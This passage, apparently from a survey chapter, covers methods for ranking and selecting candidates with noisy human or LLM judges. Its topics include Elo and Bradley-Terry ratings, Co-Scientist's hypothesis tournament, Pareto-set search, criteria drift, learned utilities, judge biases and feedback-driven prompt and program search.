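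Elo, originally a rating system for chess players, uses the same kind of formula but updates the ratings after each match. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and the winner gains more points for a less likely win. Updating after each match is convenient when new candidates keep arriving, but it makes the ratings depend on the order of matches. Suppose R, S and T start at 1200, with at most 32 points at stake in each match. If R beats S, then S beats T, then T beats R, they finish at 1198.50, 1200.74 and 1200.77 respectively. T leads by 0.03 points because its win came last.

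The Bradley-Terry model can also use graded verdicts. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) compares two AI agents by how soon each reaches each level of progress on a task. If one agent is sooner for 60% of the levels and the other for 40%, the verdict is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. Diaz counts this as (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6 of a win and fits the model to these fractions.

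Counting wins by task can still discard how much each win matters. In one of Diaz's examples, one agent completes all five tasks, while another fails one but finishes each of the other four a step sooner. The second agent wins four comparisons to one, but a user who needs every task done would choose the first.

### Co-Scientist's tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of LLM agents that uses Elo ratings to rank scientific hypotheses (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, 2025). The agents receive a research goal, such as finding an existing drug that might treat a form of leukaemia, then propose hypotheses, review them and write improved versions.

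Each hypothesis enters the tournament with a rating of 1200. For matches between top-ranked hypotheses, an LLM simulates a scientific debate over several turns before naming the better one. It compares lower-ranked hypotheses in a single turn. The system prioritizes new and highly rated hypotheses for matches and tends to pair similar ones. An improved version enters as a new competitor, is rated separately, and never replaces the original.

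This concentrates the compute-heavy comparisons among the top-rated hypotheses, from which the winner is chosen. The drawback is that a hypothesis with a low rating may have been in only a few matches. Ratings from two groups of similar hypotheses can also be compared only through matches between the groups, which are less common.

Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They gave Co-Scientist each question as a research goal and grouped its answers by rating. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. Higher-ranked answers to the same question were also more accurate on average, so easy questions do not explain the whole pattern. This is good evidence that the ratings track correctness on questions with known answers, but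 weaker evidence for open research goals, where novelty and importance also count.

For those goals, the researchers asked biomedical experts to rank the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other AI systems on 11 problems, without knowing which system produced each output. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5. The experts also gave it the highest ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Four LLM judges preferred it on 15 problems, but two of the judges were Gemini models, like the one that runs the tournament. Gottweis and colleagues consider these evaluations too small for reliable conclusions. The evaluations also compare whole systems, so they do not test whether Co-Scientist's ratings order its own hypotheses correctly.

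The laboratory results leave the same question open. Oncologists chose five of the 30 top-ranked leukaemia drug candidates to test, and three inhibited the growth of cancer cells. This is encouraging for the system as a whole, but the experts made the final selection, and nobody tested low-rated candidates for comparison.

The debates improved the individual verdicts. In 2,000 matches, a simple comparison prompt with Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured whichever hypothesis was presented second, and the debate prompt almost eliminated this bias. The debate prompt was also more accurate when both hypotheses had high ratings.

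Across 203 research goals, the best hypothesis ratings rose as Co-Scientist worked longer. Gottweis and colleagues caution that the system calculates these ratings itself, without independent ground truth. The rise shows that later hypotheses won more of the tournament's comparisons, but it isn't enough to show that they were more likely to be true.

### Finding every non-dominated candidate

A search can avoid trading one criterion against another by asking for verdicts on each criterion separately and returning every non-dominated candidate. But verdicts from people or LLMs are noisy, and an error can keep a dominated candidate or remove a non-dominated one.

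*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, October 2026) presents a method for this problem called Vector-Borda Empirical-Gap Elimination (VB-EGE) and applies it to language models. Each comparison takes two models and one criterion, such as coding, and returns a winner. The method removes a model only if another is better on every criterion, so a tie on one criterion is enough to keep it. This condition is stricter than the definition of dominance used so far.

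VB-EGE assumes that the verdicts on each criterion follow Bradley-Terry, with a separate hidden score for each model on each criterion, but it doesn't estimate those scores. Instead, it estimates each model's Borda score on each criterion by comparing the model with randomly chosen opponents and recording the share of wins. Under Bradley-Terry, a model with a higher hidden score has a better chance against any given opponent, so the Borda scores rank the models in the same order as the hidden scores. Both sets of scores therefore give the same non-dominated set.

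The search then proceeds in phases:

1. It samples enough new comparisons to roughly halve the margin of error on every undecided model's Borda scores.
2. It calculates how clearly the estimates settle each model's status. For a model that appears dominated, this gap is the rival's lead on the criterion where that lead is smallest, using the rival that makes it largest.
3. If the largest gap exceeds four times the margin of error, it accepts or rejects that model, recalculates the gaps and checks again. Otherwise, it starts another phase.

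Once the search has settled a model, it stops drawing samples for that model but keeps it as an opponent for the others. Removing it would change the pool of opponents, and therefore what every Borda score measures. The gap for a non-dominated model also accounts for the models it dominates, so that the search keeps drawing samples for it while it is still needed to reject another model.

Shan and colleagues prove that VB-EGE returns the correct set with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, if every model's gap is above zero. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of criteria and to the sum of 1/gap² over the models, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving every gap therefore roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. They also prove that no method with the same guarantee can use far fewer comparisons in the worst case.

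They tested it on three logs from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The criteria were prompt categories, such as code and mathematics. The table gives the average number of comparisons, in millions, before each method stopped.

| Method | Arena (35 models, 5 criteria) | SearchArena (8 models, 9 criteria) | VisionArena (12 models, 8 criteria) |
|---|---|---|---|
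| VB-EGE | 86.8 | 124.3 | 8.8 |
| Same Borda sampling without elimination | 1,435.7 | 492.7 | 40.4 |
| Bradley-Terry fit to evenly sampled pairs | 1,586.3 | 149.1 | 14.8 |
| Borda scores from evenly sampled pairs | 26,164.1 | 1,890.1 | 251.6 |

Elimination reduced the number of comparisons by a factor of 4 to 17. Compared with the Bradley-Terry fit, the reduction ranged from 18-fold on Arena to 17% on SearchArena. The sets contained three of the 35 Arena models, five of the eight SearchArena models and three of the 12 VisionArena models.

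The experiment used far more comparisons than anyone could collect from people. It reached 86.8 million by drawing repeatedly from the Arena log's 73,135 usable records. Every method found the correct set in all 100 trials on each log, although the guarantee allowed errors in 5% of trials, so the stopping rule seems very cautious. A less cautious rule would stop sooner but would need a new proof.

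VB-EGE also uses a scalar score within each criterion. If people's verdicts on coding formed a cycle, the Borda scores would not show it, and neither would a single overall rating.

How ties are treated affects both the resulting set of models and the number of comparisons needed. The main experiments discarded ties and verdicts that both answers were bad, which made up 28% to 38% of the records. Counting them as half a win for each side added a fourth model to the Arena set. On VisionArena, it left the set unchanged but required 13 times as many comparisons.

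## What people contribute to the rule

Every selection rule described so far depends on human choices, such as how much accuracy would justify a failed test. A person can set weights or gates before the search, compare examples so that software can learn a utility from the comparisons, choose from a shortlist at the end, or audit the rule.

| Job | What the person does | Effort in one study | What can go wrong |
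|---|---|---|---|
| Setting weights or gates | States which criteria matter and how much | Part of a 45-minute session | The person has not yet seen the candidates |
| Comparing examples | Chooses between examples so that software can infer a utility | 20 choices in a session of 10 to 14 minutes | The software may infer the wrong reason for a choice |
| Choosing from a shortlist | Reads the finalists and picks one | Two reports of about 13 pages each | Presentation may count for more than correctness |
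| Auditing the rule | Checks the rule's verdicts against their own | 45 to 75 minutes, including writing the criteria | The person's own criteria may be unsettled |

### Setting weights and gates

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, watched ten people with experience of AI systems choose one of ten language models for a task such as running a tutoring chatbot. The participants used votes from Arena, the model-comparison website, through an interface that grouped the prompts by subject. Each person could select subjects and give some double weight, and the interface recalculated the ranking immediately.

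Labels were a poor guide to what participants were weighting. One participant found that a broad category looked relevant but contained subcategories unrelated to the task. Another saw that a model was bad at comparing decimals, decided that students could manage this themselves, and gave that skill less weight "in my head". The weights stored in the software then no longer determined the choice. The study had no correct answers, so it can't show whether setting weights led people to better models.

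Gates need even more exact wording, because a single failure can exclude a candidate. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, gave nine practitioners a tool called EvalGen that turns written criteria into automatic pass-or-fail checks. The practitioners used it to check a language model that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. Two participants wanted no hashtags in the output. One meant that the model should ignore "#Nike", while the other wanted it to return "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both a check for the # character, which matched only the second participant's grades.

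### Criteria that change as people read

Shankar and colleagues also found that reading outputs changed people's criteria, an effect they call criteria drift. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

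The same could happen with the five candidate programs. A user who requires programs to pass all 50 tests might read candidate C's rationale, decide that empty files don't matter, and relax that requirement.

When people revise their criteria after seeing outputs, the change may be an improvement or an overreaction to a few examples. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this question after comparing the criteria that experts and lay users wrote before and after seeing outputs. Some themes became less common afterwards, possibly because the examples had narrowed people's attention.

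Two later studies tested whether people's judgements change when the thing they are judging does not. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which was not statistically significant. Individual ratings were so noisy that a change of less than about 4.4 points could be chance. The weight people gave to each criterion did not change significantly either. These results are better evidence of noise than of drift, despite the paper's title.

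Zhang and colleagues also fitted an LLM evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to select ideas for the second. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher, but the gain disappeared after they subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea. They conclude that fitting the evaluator to one round produced only a temporary improvement. However, the corrected estimate's 95% confidence interval, −0.77 to 0.45, includes the original gain of 0.29, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the improvement lasted.

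*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) gives stronger evidence of a changing standard. It covers 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of votes in which both answers were rated bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share also rose among votes from the same network address, so new voters do not explain the whole increase. Among votes with a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

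The log contains no prompt text, so Chen and colleagues could control for difficulty only through labels such as language and problem type. Harder questions may therefore explain some of the rise.

### What drift means for a utility fixed in advance

When a reviewer becomes stricter, the same candidate may still be best, but a fixed threshold becomes harder to reach. A search that stops when the reviewer gives a candidate 4 out of 5 will therefore run longer. Having the reviewer regrade a few unchanged reference candidates in each round reveals the shift. Chen and colleagues tested a similar correction that estimated the monthly change from other models' pairs, and it reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

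New or reinterpreted criteria are a bigger problem because they can change the ranking. If the evaluator measured the relevant quality, the user can recompute scores from stored records. Otherwise the evaluator has to run the candidates again, and the search may already have discarded those the new rule would favour.

This is a reason to read some outputs before setting the utility. One participant in the EvalGen study suggested requiring at least 20. The user can then keep the rule fixed during a run and revise it between runs. Testing the revised rule on outputs that did not prompt the revision helps show whether the rule has improved in general.

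### Learning a utility from ratings

People who cannot state their weights may still be able to rate examples. Kitch and Shah learn a utility from data in which evaluators score each item on several criteria and then give it an overall score. They model the overall score y for criterion scores x as

y = f(x) + noise

and assume only that f is isotonic, meaning that a higher score on any criterion never lowers the result. An isotonic function can never rank a dominated record above the one that dominates it, although it may give them equal scores.

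This assumption allows the value of one criterion to depend on another. Suppose a reviewer scores programs from 1 to 4 on correctness and clarity. Among poor programs, the reviewer cares more about correctness and prefers (2, 1) to (1, 2). Among good programs, the reviewer cares more about clarity and prefers (3, 4) to (4, 3). An isotonic function can represent both preferences, but a weighted sum cannot, because the first preference requires more weight on correctness and the second requires more weight on clarity.

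The drawback of such a flexible model is that it can fit noise. Kitch and Shah therefore choose an isotonic function f and a weighted sum g together to minimise

average of (f(x) − y)² + λ × average of (f(x) − g(x))²

The first term measures how badly f fits the ratings, and the second measures how far f departs from a weighted sum. With λ = 0, f can take any isotonic shape, while a very large λ forces it to be a weighted sum. The algorithm fits f to three quarters of the data for each of several values of λ, keeps the value whose f best predicts the remaining quarter, and then refits f to all the data.

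Kitch and Shah prove that the method does nearly as well as linear regression when the true rule is a weighted sum, and that it can learn any isotonic rule given enough data, though it may need a lot. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many ratings with two criteria and 64 times as many with six.

In simulations with two criteria and a worst-criterion utility, linear regression had 1.2 times the error of the new method after 50 ratings and more than 13 times the error after 1,000.

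They also tested the method on Tripadvisor hotel reviews, in which guests rate six aspects of a stay and the stay as a whole. The four data sets contained between 197,000 and 371,000 reviews. For all 2019 reviews, the average squared error in predicting the overall rating was 0.245 with linear regression and 0.217 with the new method. The isotonic function that best fits the test reviews still has an error of 0.204, because guests who give the same six ratings often give different overall ratings. The error above this minimum fell from 0.041 to 0.013, or by 69%. Across the four data sets, the total error fell by 8% to 12%, and the error above the minimum fell by 54% to 69%.

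The method therefore describes the guests' shared rule much better than a weighted sum does, but it predicts one guest's rating only slightly better. The learned function also shows a pattern that a weighted sum would miss. With the other aspects at three stars, raising service from one star to two makes a large difference, and raising it from four to five makes almost none.

Paper reviews showed the opposite pattern. Kitch and Shah analysed 75,859 reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers score soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and the whole paper from 0 to 10. An extra point on one criterion added about 0.4 to the overall score when the other criteria were at 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they were at 3 or 4. The algorithm chose λ = 0, and the weighted sum predicted held-out scores worse than every other setting.

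Few users of an automated evaluator have thousands of rated examples. The method is best suited to teams with a large log of past reviews, because linear regression did almost as well in the simulations with only 50 ratings.

### Putting learned weights into words

Learning from a few choices is harder when the options have no criterion scores. Software can represent a film or an answer as an embedding, a list of thousands of numbers produced by a language model, but 20 choices are far too few to determine thousands of weights.

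*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) reduces the problem to ten named weights. An LLM first writes reasons for choosing each option in many sample pairs and groups the reasons into dimensions, such as "privacy" for moral dilemmas or "emotional depth" for films. It then compares options on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the comparisons into scores. Finally, a regression finds the combination of embedding numbers that best matches the scores on each dimension.

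In the experiments, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. After each of the 20 choices, some participants saw three inferences about their preferences, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could adjust it on a five-level scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". The software then estimated the weights from both the choices and the corrections.

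The table shows the change in accuracy on choices held out from the fitting, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Keeping or removing statements, compared with choices alone | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adjusting statements, compared with choices alone | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All the gains are statistically significant, but the small loss is not. However, random dimensions are a weak baseline. Wojtowicz and colleagues also used a standard statistical method to find the ten dimensions on which the options varied most. These predicted film choices about as well as the named dimensions did, and dilemma choices slightly less well. The main advantage of named dimensions is therefore that people can read and correct them without losing accuracy. Corrections helped most when the software had seen only a few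 choices.

People who corrected a profile of their tastes by keeping or removing statements about films clearly preferred the corrected version, although it predicted their choices no better. A user's approval is therefore not enough to validate a learned utility, and a few held-out choices provide a better test.

The method may work less well for judging LLM answers. The dimensions it found for these answers captured only 6% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films, and Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test the LLM-answer dimensions with people. An evaluator that already has named criteria needs only the correction step. For instance, it could show the user "You would give up one point of accuracy to save 20 ms" and let them change the number.

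### Choosing from a shortlist

A person who chooses at the end sees complete candidates and doesn't have to explain the choice. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied such choices on a website where users submit their own data and questions. Two AI agents each write a full analysis, and the user picks one without knowing which models produced them. The researchers collected 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models. They then asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro to judge a sample of 500 pairs.

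Each LLM judge agreed with the user on 66% to 67% of the pairs. The table shows how often users and judges chose the analysis with each feature, excluding pairs that were equal on it. Tool calls are steps where an agent uses software, for example to run code.

| Feature of the chosen analysis | Users | Average of the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
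| Faster to produce | 37.4% | 31.1% |
| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |

Users were more drawn to figures and pages. The judges were more drawn to signs of work behind the report, and emphasised validation and statistical support in their explanations. The exact gaps between the two groups may not generalise beyond the sample. Across all 2,038 votes, users chose the analysis with more figures only 57.2% of the time and the one with more pages 50.4% of the time, much less often than in the sample. These results are correlations, so they don't show that adding a chart would win votes.

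In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these pairs, and the judges chose it in 68% to 78%. This comparison favours the judges, because they also decided which report was more correct. In one case, the user preferred a report with stronger charts, while all three judges preferred the other report. Two of them gave it credit for the point that a non-significant result does not prove two groups are the same.

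The evaluators' rankings of the 12 models also differed from the users' ranking, with correlations of 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.54 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.46 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of the difference must be chance, since 500 votes average fewer than eight per pair of models. Sun and colleagues also had only one user's vote on each pair of responses, so it is unclear how often a second user would have agreed.

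Other evidence suggests that people can miss errors even when an answer is either right or wrong. Jung and colleagues examined Arena votes on mathematics problems and used two LLMs to check the answers. When only one answer was correct, voters who picked a winner chose the correct one 74% of the time. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that human evaluators relied on surface cues, such as length and the number of references, and merged several criteria into a few general impressions.

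Checking correctness before people see the shortlist would reduce this risk. Users could then choose the clearest of the reports that passed, a judgement they are well placed to make.

### Auditing the rule

An audit compares the rule's verdicts with a person's on the same outputs. EvalGen reports the share of bad outputs that the checks reject and the share of good outputs that they reject by mistake, using the user's judgment of which outputs are good or bad. When Shankar and colleagues asked participants whether the checks matched their grades, the answers ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

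When participants looked at outputs they had not graded, all but one focused on those the checks had rejected. This finds good outputs that failed but misses bad outputs that passed, so an auditor should read a sample of the rejected outputs and a sample of the passed ones. People are also unreliable on some criteria, such as word counts, which code can check exactly.

A learned utility can help select cases for an audit. Kitch and Shah compared each ICLR reviewer's overall score with the score the reviewers' shared rule would give for the same criterion scores. The median difference was about 0.8 points out of 10, but 1% of reviews differed by more than 3 points. In a simplified model that accepts the 29% of papers with the highest average score, replacing every overall score with the shared rule's score would change 16% of decisions. A reviewer may have a good reason to depart from the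 rule, such as a flaw that none of the criteria cover, so a large difference is a reason to reread the review rather than overwrite its score.

Agreement between LLM judges does not replace this work. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that judges checking other judges can become consistent with one another while moving away from human judgement, and recommends comparing them with people or with task results. In DSArena, the three judges matched users at similar rates, but all preferred analyses with more tool calls, so a second LLM judge would probably not have exposed that preference.

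### Whose preferences count

*LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for people who use LLM judges, includes a question about whose values the criteria reflect. The same question applies to human votes. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of the prompts in an Arena data set of 135,634 votes concerned programming and AI. The overall ranking therefore gives those subjects a large weight that no user chose.

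Choosing different weights can change the ranking considerably. None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics.

User-defined weights change how much each subject counts, but not who voted. If a teacher gives mathematics more weight, the ranking will still reflect which explanations Arena's visitors liked, and those may not be the ones that help a 14-year-old. The voters matter even more on political questions. Among 81 votes on political or historical disputes in which at least one answer took a side, answers that took a side won 54% of the time (confidence interval 44% to 65%). These voters showed no clear overall preference for neutral answers, and a different group could produce a different ranking. Jung and colleagues warn that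 pooled votes may favour the most active groups, and that people who set their own weights may build in narrow goals or their organisation's biases.

If only one person will use the chosen program, that person's preferences can decide. For a shared program, one option is to learn a separate utility for each group, as Kitch and Shah did for business, couple and family travellers, and check whether the groups would choose the same candidate. If they would, their disagreement about weights doesn't affect the decision. But suppose the developers who maintain the program want candidate A because it is easier to read, and the analysts who use its results want candidate B because it is more accurate. Averaging everyone's weights could select either one, depending on how many people from each group took part.

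## What a search keeps and how it uses written feedback

A search applies its selection rule to each measurement record to decide which candidates survive. It also shows the record to the proposer, the LLM that writes new candidates. The selection rule and the proposer can use different parts of the record.

Candidate C, for example, fails the gate because it passes only 48 of 50 tests, regardless of its rationale. The rationale doesn't affect C's rank, but it could largely determine whether the next version passes. If it includes the detail that both failures involve an empty input file, the proposer can use it to fix that case, which the score alone wouldn't identify. The proposer can use the rationale only if the search keeps C, or at least its record, after the gate rejects it.

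*GEPA* partly separates the two uses by dividing its training examples into two groups. On the first group, the evaluator returns scores and text, such as compiler errors or failed rubric items, and an LLM uses the text to rewrite a prompt. The new prompt joins the pool if it scores higher than its parent on the examples whose feedback the LLM just read. On the second group, *GEPA* uses only the scores, which determine later parents and the final prompt. The LLM therefore can't tailor a prompt to the examples that decide those two choices.

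Extra metrics can help the proposer in the same way. The system in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) searches for the program with the highest single fitness score, but part of its improvement over earlier systems came from showing the LLM more metrics.

### What a reason adds to a verdict

Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, measured how much the written part contributes. Their evaluator compares a new candidate x with the incumbent x* and returns two things:

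E(x, x*) = (p, r)

Here p is 1 if x is better and 0 otherwise, and r is text explaining why the winner is better and how to improve it. Only p determines whether x replaces x*. The search stores r even when x loses, and the LLM reads all the stored reasons before it writes the next candidate.

When the candidates are drawings, GPT-5-mini compares two images in both orders, and a verdict counts only if the two results agree. A typical reason for a verdict is that the unicorn's legs should connect to its body. When the candidates are molecules, a formula scores each one on its predicted binding to a protein and its resemblance to known drugs, and chemistry software supplies the details for the written feedback.

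The researchers ran the molecule search on six proteins with different kinds of feedback.

| Feedback to the LLM | Average score |
|---|---|
| Verdicts and reasons | 9.91 |
| Verdicts only | 8.17 |
| None (independent attempts) | 8.13 |
| Reasons shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

Verdicts alone were hardly better than no feedback, and misplaced reasons were worse than none. The gain from adding genuine reasons to the verdicts ranged from 0.4 points on one protein to 4.8 on another. In another test on three proteins, the search did worse on two with 25% of the reasons shuffled than with 50%, so results probably vary a lot between runs. The large average gain is still good evidence that reasons help.

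The theory of comparison-based search suggests why. In Scheinberg and Xiong's method, the number of comparisons needed to find a good direction grows with the number of dimensions, whereas a written reason can suggest a direction after one comparison. Lee, Boen and Finn prove that, under idealised assumptions, a search guided by reasons converges at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. They offer this result as motivation, not as a guarantee for searches over text.

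### Scores, summaries or full traces

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested how much detail the proposer needs. Their candidates are harnesses, the code around a language model. The proposer is a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, that can search a folder containing the code, scores and execution traces (logs of prompts, tool calls and outputs) of every earlier harness.

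The researchers compared three versions of this folder on a text-classification task. The accuracies are for the examples used during the search.

| Information for the proposer | Median harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and LLM-written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

With full traces, the median harness was better than the best harness from either of the other versions. Summaries gave no clear benefit, perhaps because they left out the details that explain a failure. The comparison covers one task and one proposer, but the gap is large.

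A search on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, shows how a detailed history can help. Two early candidates each combined a code fix with prompt changes, and both scored lower than before. The proposer identified the shared prompt changes as the likely cause and tested the code fixes separately. It later switched to a safer addition, which became the best candidate of the run. With only the two low scores, it might have attributed the drop to the code fixes.

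The full traces from a single evaluation can contain up to 10 million tokens (units of text), while the earlier methods that Lee, Nair and colleagues reviewed used 100 to 30,000 tokens of context per step. The proposer therefore has to choose what to read, and in the most demanding setting it opened a median of 82 files per iteration. The researchers think the approach became practical only in early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough.

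### One incumbent or an archive

A search can keep feedback without keeping every candidate as a possible parent. Feedback Descent stores every written reason but builds only on the incumbent, whereas an archive keeps several candidates as possible parents.

Keeping a single incumbent is simple and requires only one comparison per new candidate. But the search can stall at a program that no small edit improves, even if a slightly worse program would have led to a better one. The result can also depend on the order in which candidates arrive.

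*GEPA* compared three ways of choosing parents and kept the rest of the system fixed. The scores are averages over four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B.

| Parents | Average score |
|---|---|
| No search | 48.84 |
| Always the best prompt | 54.89 |
| The four best prompts | 53.95 |
| Prompts that lead on at least one example | 61.28 |

Keeping the four best prompts did no better than keeping one, possibly because prompts with high averages all had the same strengths. In chip design, however, *CoEvoP&R* (2026) got better layouts from an archive of several top designs and their scores than from the best design's scores alone. Its full archive, which also records how each component performed and which attempts failed, did better still.

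Good feedback may partly make up for the lack of an archive. On the same four tasks, Feedback Descent averaged 62.4 to GEPA's 61.3 with Qwen3 8B, and 66.6 to GEPA's 67.0 with GPT-4.1 mini. The methods also differ in how they produce feedback and how many prompts they rewrite at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the archive.

Some systems keep many incumbents. OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, sorts programs into cells by their features. According to *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), a new program enters an occupied cell only if it scores strictly higher than the program already there. A mediocre program can therefore survive if it differs enough from the better ones. *Raven* (2026) sorts harnesses by the part edited and the type of failure. A harness must pass a separate test to become a parent, so it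 can enter the archive without the search building on it.

### Dominance over examples

GEPA's Pareto selection compares prompts across task examples, all scored with the same metric. Suppose three prompts each attempt four examples.

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

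P dominates R, so R cannot be a parent. GEPA chooses between the remaining prompts with probability proportional to the number of examples on which each has or ties for the best score. P therefore has a 75% chance of being chosen and Q has a 25% chance. Selecting by average score would rank R above Q, even though Q is the only prompt that solves example 4.

This preserves skill at different kinds of input but doesn't preserve trade-offs between different kinds of metric. Making Q ten times as fast as P wouldn't change Q's chance of selection. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score, which is easy to compute because every example uses the same scale. *EvoRank* (2026), which evolves programs for ranking search results, applies dominance across different kinds of metric. Its archive covers two measures of ranking quality and one of revenue, and it uses a single combined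 score only to break ties.

GEPA's condition for parents is also stricter than non-dominance. Suppose three prompts score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6) on two examples. No prompt dominates another, but the balanced one is best on neither example, so it never becomes a parent. *AdaGEPA* (2026) notes that this condition affects only the choice of parent and removes nothing from the pool. GEPA would therefore return the balanced prompt, which has the highest average, without having tried to improve it.

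### Separate parents for separate objectives

*MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies dominance to three kinds of metric. For each user request, the system searches for a better policy, a short set of instructions on how an AI agent should plan, use tools, check its work and stop. The task score measures how many of the request's constraints the agent meets, weighted by importance. The trajectory score measures whether the agent's steps are valid, well supported and free of waste. The risk score measures how far untrusted text, such as instructions hidden in a web page, influences the agent.

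The search works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the request with its default policy. This complete run, or rollout, gives the first candidate.
2. For each objective, the system picks the archived candidate with the best score as a parent. Parents for trajectory and safety must also have a task score within 0.02 of the archive's best.
3. An LLM reads the parent's run, its scores and the evaluator's diagnostics, such as a note that the agent missed a budget limit. It then writes a new policy aimed at that objective.
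4. The agent starts the request again under each new policy, without seeing the diagnostics.
5. The system adds the new candidates to the archive and removes any that another candidate dominates.

With m objectives and G generations, the search takes 1 + mG rollouts. Three objectives and two generations therefore take seven.

The system applies the user's order of priorities only after the search. It excludes candidates with a lower task score or a higher risk than the first run, then ranks the rest lexicographically by trajectory, then safety, then task score. The first run stays eligible in case no other candidate is better.

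One request was for a three-day family trip from Columbus to Newark for at most $1,200.

| Candidate | Task | Trajectory | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.650 | 0.937 | 0.900 |
| Aimed at task | 0.975 | 0.947 | 0.230 |
| Aimed at trajectory | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| Aimed at safety | 0.975 | 0.947 | 0.300 |
| Final choice, from the second generation | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.230 |

After the first generation, the archive kept the task and trajectory candidates, because the task candidate dominated the other two. With equal weights, and risk subtracted from 1, the task candidate averages 0.897 and the trajectory candidate 0.882, so a search that kept only the highest average would have built on the task candidate. MOAE also built on the trajectory candidate, whose diagnostics showed that the agent had not checked the total cost. The new policy added that check, and its candidate met every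 constraint and became the final choice. The task candidate might have led to an equally good policy, but because the archive kept both, MOAE did not have to choose between them.

### MOAE against a weighted sum

Jiang and colleagues compared searches on 180 requests from TravelPlanner, a travel-planning benchmark, with seven rollouts per request. The weighted-sum search gave the objectives equal weight and accepted a new candidate only if its sum was higher than its parent's. "Best of seven" ran the original policy seven times. All three methods used the same final selection rule. Each table cell gives the task score, the trajectory score and the risk.

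| Search | Qwen3-30B | Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.546, 0.964, 0.391 | 0.792, 0.972, 0.207 | 0.643, 0.926, 0.280 |
| Best of seven | 0.557, 0.969, 0.369 | 0.816, 0.967, 0.280 | 0.705, 0.919, 0.244 |
| MOAE | 0.585, 0.972, 0.400 | 0.844, 0.974, 0.208 | 0.726, 0.935, 0.179 |

MOAE had higher task and trajectory scores than the weighted sum with all three models. Its risk was much lower with DeepSeek and about the same with the other two.

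The weighted sum is a weak baseline, though, because its task scores were lower than those of the best of seven independent attempts with every model. It could return only candidates accepted during the search, while MOAE could select from all seven, so part of the gap may come from MOAE's wider final choice rather than from better parents. MOAE's task scores were only 0.02 to 0.03 higher than those of best of seven.

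Changing the weights did not close the weighted sum's gap with MOAE on task score. With Gemma, doubling the weight on task relative to each of the other objectives raised the weighted sum's task score to 0.814, still below MOAE's 0.844. Doubling the weight on safety cut risk to 0.142, below MOAE's 0.208, but the task score fell to 0.742. Jiang and colleagues accept that they have not shown MOAE to be better than every possible weighting.

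They also removed parts of the system in turn. The table shows the change from the first run with Gemma. A valid trajectory has no invalid, repeated or premature steps.

| Version | Task score | Valid trajectories | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | +0.096 | +35.9 points | −0.096 |
| No archive | +0.087 | +26.1 points | −0.079 |
| No diagnostics | +0.047 | +31.7 points | −0.079 |
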